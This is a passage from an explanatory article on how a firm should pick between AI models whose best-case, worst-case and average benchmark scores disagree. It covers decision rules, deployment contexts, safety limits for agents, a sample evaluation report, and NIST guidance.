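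The drawback is that a tiny difference near the minimum can decide the outcome. If the minimum is 70, B passes with its worst-case score of 72, but on 100 questions that score has a standard error of 4.5 points. A tester would need about 1,400 questions, with the score still at 72, to show with 95% confidence that the true score is above 70.

The last rule in the table is Mizrahi and colleagues' combined performance score:

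CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)).

The score is 0.90 × (1 − 0.233), or 0.69, for A and 0.78 × (1 − 0.03), or 0.76, for B. The team recommends using it to choose a model for a platform with many different tasks, or for a chatbot whose users can see the prompts. A high maximum raises the score and a large gap between the maximum and the average lowers it, but the formula does not include the minimum.

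CPS can also fall when a model improves. A model that scores 80 under one prompt and 50 under nine others has a CPS of 0.584. If its best score rises to 95 and the other nine stay the same, its CPS drops to 0.565. With the other seven rules, raising a model's score under one condition can never hurt that model. This makes CPS a poor basis for a purchase, though the maximum and the average it combines are both useful.

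### How much weight the best case needs

Under Hurwicz's rule, the model with the higher ceiling wins only if α is above a break-even weight:

break-even α = lead on the floor / (lead on the floor + lead on the ceiling).

The table gives this weight for the invented pair and for two real pairs, one from Parupudi and an older one from Cao and colleagues.

| Higher ceiling | Higher floor | Lead on ceiling | Lead on floor | Break-even α |
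|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Model B | 12 | 32 | 73% |
| gemma4-31b | qwen3-14b | 8.2 | 25.3 | 76% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | Llama-2-70b-chat | 7.52 | 0.65 | 8% |

In both real pairs, the models' ranking reverses between best-case and worst-case scores, but the two reversals lead to different decisions. Someone who cares equally about both scores should choose qwen3-14b from the first pair and Gemma-1.1-7b-it from the second. A report that gave only the rankings would make the two cases look the same.

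The break-even weight depends on the scores used to calculate it. For a deployer who reads generated answers, the two likelihood configurations don't apply, and qwen3-14b's lead in worst-case score could be as small as 3.4 points, which would put the break-even weight at 29%. If the deployer also labels options with letters, gemma4-31b's worst-case score is at least as high as qwen3-14b's, and gemma4-31b is the better choice at any weight above zero.

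Llama-2-70b-chat's lead in worst-case score could be due to chance. A true lead of 2 points would raise the break-even weight on the best-case score to 21%, and with no true lead Gemma would win at any weight above zero. A firm also couldn't reach Gemma's best-case score with one fixed template, since each request had its own best wording.

### Matching the rule to the use

Two facts about the deployment narrow the choice of rule: who controls the condition, and what happens after a failure.

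| Use | Suggested rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | Highest maximum, checked on new questions | The firm can use its best prompt every time |
| Open chat | Expected value over real traffic, with the worst tenth as a check | Customers choose the wording |
| Drafts that a person reviews | Highest average, after the cost of checking | The reviewer catches most failures |
| Unattended agent | Minimums for the worst condition and for pass^k, then the best average | Nobody catches a failure in time |
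| Severe or irreversible harm | A separate limit for each level of harm, then the best average | Good results elsewhere can't undo the harm |

If an open chat service has no logs yet, the firm can't calculate an expected value. As long as every model in the comparison is a serious option, Savage's rule is a reasonable substitute because it limits how much the firm could lose by picking the wrong one. After the service has run for a few weeks, the firm can choose again using data from real traffic.

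#### A person reviews each answer

A reviewer makes a low floor much cheaper. Suppose an employee needs 10 minutes to write a reply and 2 minutes to check a draft, and writes the reply from scratch whenever the draft is wrong. If a draft is right with probability p, the average time per reply in minutes is

2 + 10 × (1 − p).

Under prompt 3, this comes to 8 minutes with A and 4.8 with B. Even at its worst, A saves time, and a model would waste time only if it were right in fewer than 20% of cases.

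But reviewers miss some errors. If the employee overlooks one wrong draft in ten, 6% of A's replies under prompt 3 are sent with errors, compared with 2.8% of B's. The firm should measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for example by adding known mistakes to the drafts they check. If reviewers catch few of them, the firm should choose as if the model were working alone.

#### The agent works alone

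An unattended agent needs a higher minimum score than one whose work a person checks. The right minimum depends on the job, but how well current staff do the work is a practical starting point. If an insurer's staff settle 95% of routine claims correctly, the insurer can test whether the agent does too under its worst realistic condition. The comparison is fair only if staff and agent handle the same claims and the same people mark both without knowing whose work they are marking.

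#### A failure could do severe harm

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They treat any decline in it as a hard constraint, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their separate safety score is

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation,

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

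This score can still hide rare serious violations. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A firm should therefore set a limit for each level of severity. For example, it might allow formatting errors in customer records in up to 2% of tasks, but no unauthorised payments.

Testing can't confirm very strict limits. If an agent completes n independent test runs without a serious violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a limit of one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 runs without a serious violation. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, far stricter than a benchmark with a few hundred tasks could confirm. The insurer would do better to restrict what the agent can do, for instance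 by requiring a person's approval for payments above a certain amount, which would also make the choice of model matter less.

### When the average is enough

The average score is a sufficient guide when there are many requests, each failure does about the same small amount of harm, and the firm can correct failures. For example, the owner of a service that suggests tags for holiday photographs cares about the total number of bad tags, which the average score predicts directly.

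If one model leads under every realistic condition, the firm doesn't have to choose a rule, because all the rules rank that model first except the combined performance score, which can rank it lower. The firm still has to test several conditions to find out whether one model leads in all of them.

A very high average also limits how low the floor can be. With m equally weighted conditions and an average of a percent,

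floor ≥ 100 − m × (100 − a).

If a model averages 98% over three prompts, its score on the worst prompt is at least 94%. With the same average over 26 conditions, its worst score could be as low as 48%, because all the failures could fall under one condition. Reports that average over many conditions should therefore also give the minimum score.

### A one-page report

A report on the choice should let a reader check the rule, the evidence and the circumstances that would change the choice. In the invented example below, an insurer chooses between A and B, and the three prompts represent three ways its customers write.

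| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which model answers claims questions without staff review |
| Rule, fixed before testing | Reject any model with a floor below 60, then take the higher traffic-weighted average |
| Models | A and B, in the versions on sale on 1 September |
| Questions | 400 past claims questions with known answers |
| Conditions | 3 kinds of request: web form (50% of traffic), email (25%), short chat message (25%) |
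| Customers control | Channel, wording and spelling |
| The insurer controls | Standing instructions, temperature, one attempt per request |
| The provider controls | Model updates |
| Runs | 1 per question, condition and model (2,400 answers) |
| Harness | The insurer's own claims software, without tools |
| Grader | A language model that sees the known answer. Staff who did not know which model wrote each answer agreed with 97 of 100 marks |
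| Tuning | 10 versions of the standing instructions for each model, tried on 200 other questions |
| Left out | Scanned letters, which staff will handle |
| Calculation | Score each condition over all questions, then take the highest and lowest |
| Would change the choice | A compulsory web form, since A leads by 12 points there |

| Score in % (95% interval) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best condition | 90 (87–93), web form | 78 (74–82), web form |
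| Traffic-weighted average | 72.5 (69.5–75.5) | 75.8 (74.1–77.4) |
| Worst condition | 40 (35–45), chat message | 72 (68–76), chat message |
| Result | Rejected | Chosen |

The insurer can explain its choice by the 32-point gap between the models' floors, which settles the question. B's lead on the average would not settle it alone, because that lead is 3.3 points and its margin of error is about 3.4 if the two models' errors are unrelated. B's three scores are close enough that its true ceiling and floor could be nearly equal, so the insurer has no reason, from this report, to expect B to do better on web forms than on email.

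The line on calculation matters because different methods can give very different best-case and worst-case scores. In Parupudi's study, gemma4-31b scored 88.6% under its best single configuration and 30.6% under its worst, but it answered 98% of the questions correctly under at least one of the 26 configurations and only 4% under all of them.

The lines on who controls each condition show which scores the insurer could improve without changing models. If B's worst score had come from the insurer's standing instructions, the insurer could have rewritten them. It can't rewrite its customers' chat messages, but it could replace the chat box with a form.

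### What current guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers many of the same items in its guidance. It asks evaluators to state their objective in the report, to test under conditions close to real use and, if they adjust a prompt over several rounds, to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends checking an automated grader against human judgement on a representative sample. The guidance excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between a model with a better best-case score and one with a better worst-case score.

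According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues, NIST's draft says that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior" and treats measuring worst cases as an emerging practice. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and describes it as preliminary. It wrote the draft mainly for technical staff but also expects it to help people who use evaluation reports when buying systems.

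The Princeton team asks NIST to go further and have reports include worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average. It also wants several runs of every task to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The insurer's report does not meet that standard. Running each question five times would raise the number of answers from 2,400 to 12,000, which is worthwhile mainly if the insurer cares whether two customers with the same claim get the same answer.

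The team's comment also supports reporting the grader on its own line. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed customer-service tasks with known grading errors, nearly every agent's stated confidence matched its results more closely.

Another NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the intervals. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model to separate the sources of variation in their scores. It did this to estimate generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider range of questions that a benchmark's questions represent. A buyer needs this number because its customers will not ask the benchmark's exact questions.

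Standard report formats are still at an early stage. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes one, on the grounds that reporting standards have not kept pace with the spread of language models. *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), announces draft templates for public documents about AI systems, with comments open until 16 September. For buyers, the most relevant draft may be NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Its comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

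### Objections to reporting both ends

#### Two numbers confuse buyers

A manager who asks which model to buy may not want best-case, worst-case and average scores for each one, so the writer can open the report with the chosen model and the rule used to choose it, then list the scores below. If the same model leads on every measure, the writer can state that in one sentence and put the scores in an appendix.

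Reporting one score instead of two still requires choosing a condition, and the reader can't see that choice. Mark Przybocki, who heads a NIST division, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that one number often isn't enough to describe a system's performance.

The objection is stronger against a worst-case score reported on its own. A worst score of 40 may scare a buyer away from a model that is better for nearly all of the buyer's customers. The report should give the share of traffic that the score applies to, as the insurer's report does, or state that the share is unknown.

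#### Testing both ends costs more

Testing 12 conditions takes 12 times as many answers as testing one, if the number of questions stays the same. This is often manageable when the answers are short. Parupudi's whole study ran on four graphics processors, though its generated answers were very short. Long agent tasks take far more computing, so testing every condition may be impractical.

A firm can save money by testing in two stages. With five candidates, 12 conditions and 400 questions, the full grid needs 24,000 answers. The firm could first test all five on 200 questions under two conditions, the most common one and the one it expects to be hardest, which takes 2,000 answers. Testing the best two models on the full grid takes another 9,600, for a total of 11,600, less than half the original number. The first stage may eliminate a model that would have won, so the firm should keep a third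 candidate if the scores are close.

The extra testing is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. A firm that will use one fixed prompt and review every answer can skip most of it. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget.

#### Vendors can choose the conditions

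This is the most serious of the three objections. If A's vendor drops prompt 3 from the test, A's average rises to 80 and B's only to 76.5. A now has the higher expected value and the lower maximum regret, at 5 against B's 12. B still has the higher worst-case score, but by 5 points instead of 32.

Adding conditions can have a similar effect. If the vendor keeps prompt 3 but adds three near-copies of prompt 1 that score the same as the original, A's average becomes 78.3 and B's 76.5. The ceilings, floors and regrets don't change, because the copies add no new extremes. Weighting by traffic prevents this, since the four versions split the original prompt's traffic, but it doesn't prevent the vendor from leaving out a condition that customers will meet.

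A single score is at least as easy to manipulate as a pair of best-case and worst-case scores, because a vendor has to find only one condition in which its model scores well, and the report may not mention any others. Reporting both scores with the full list of conditions lets readers see which conditions were chosen and question omissions, such as the absence of chat messages.

MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme in which NIST tests models on data that developers never see, with common metrics and scoring. Keeping the data secret stops developers from training on the test, but a buyer would still need to know whether NIST's conditions resemble its own.

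A buyer is best protected if it writes the conditions and the rule before any vendor sees them, runs every candidate itself, and holds back a few conditions for a final check. It needs a contract that gives it the right to do this. The US government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, has published a draft contract clause covering government rights to evaluate AI systems, as FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports. The agency also plans to write guidelines and checklists with NIST for other agencies to adopt. A private insurer has less bargaining power than a government, but it can ask for a trial period long enough to collect its own 2,400 answers, and for notice of model updates so that it can repeat the test.
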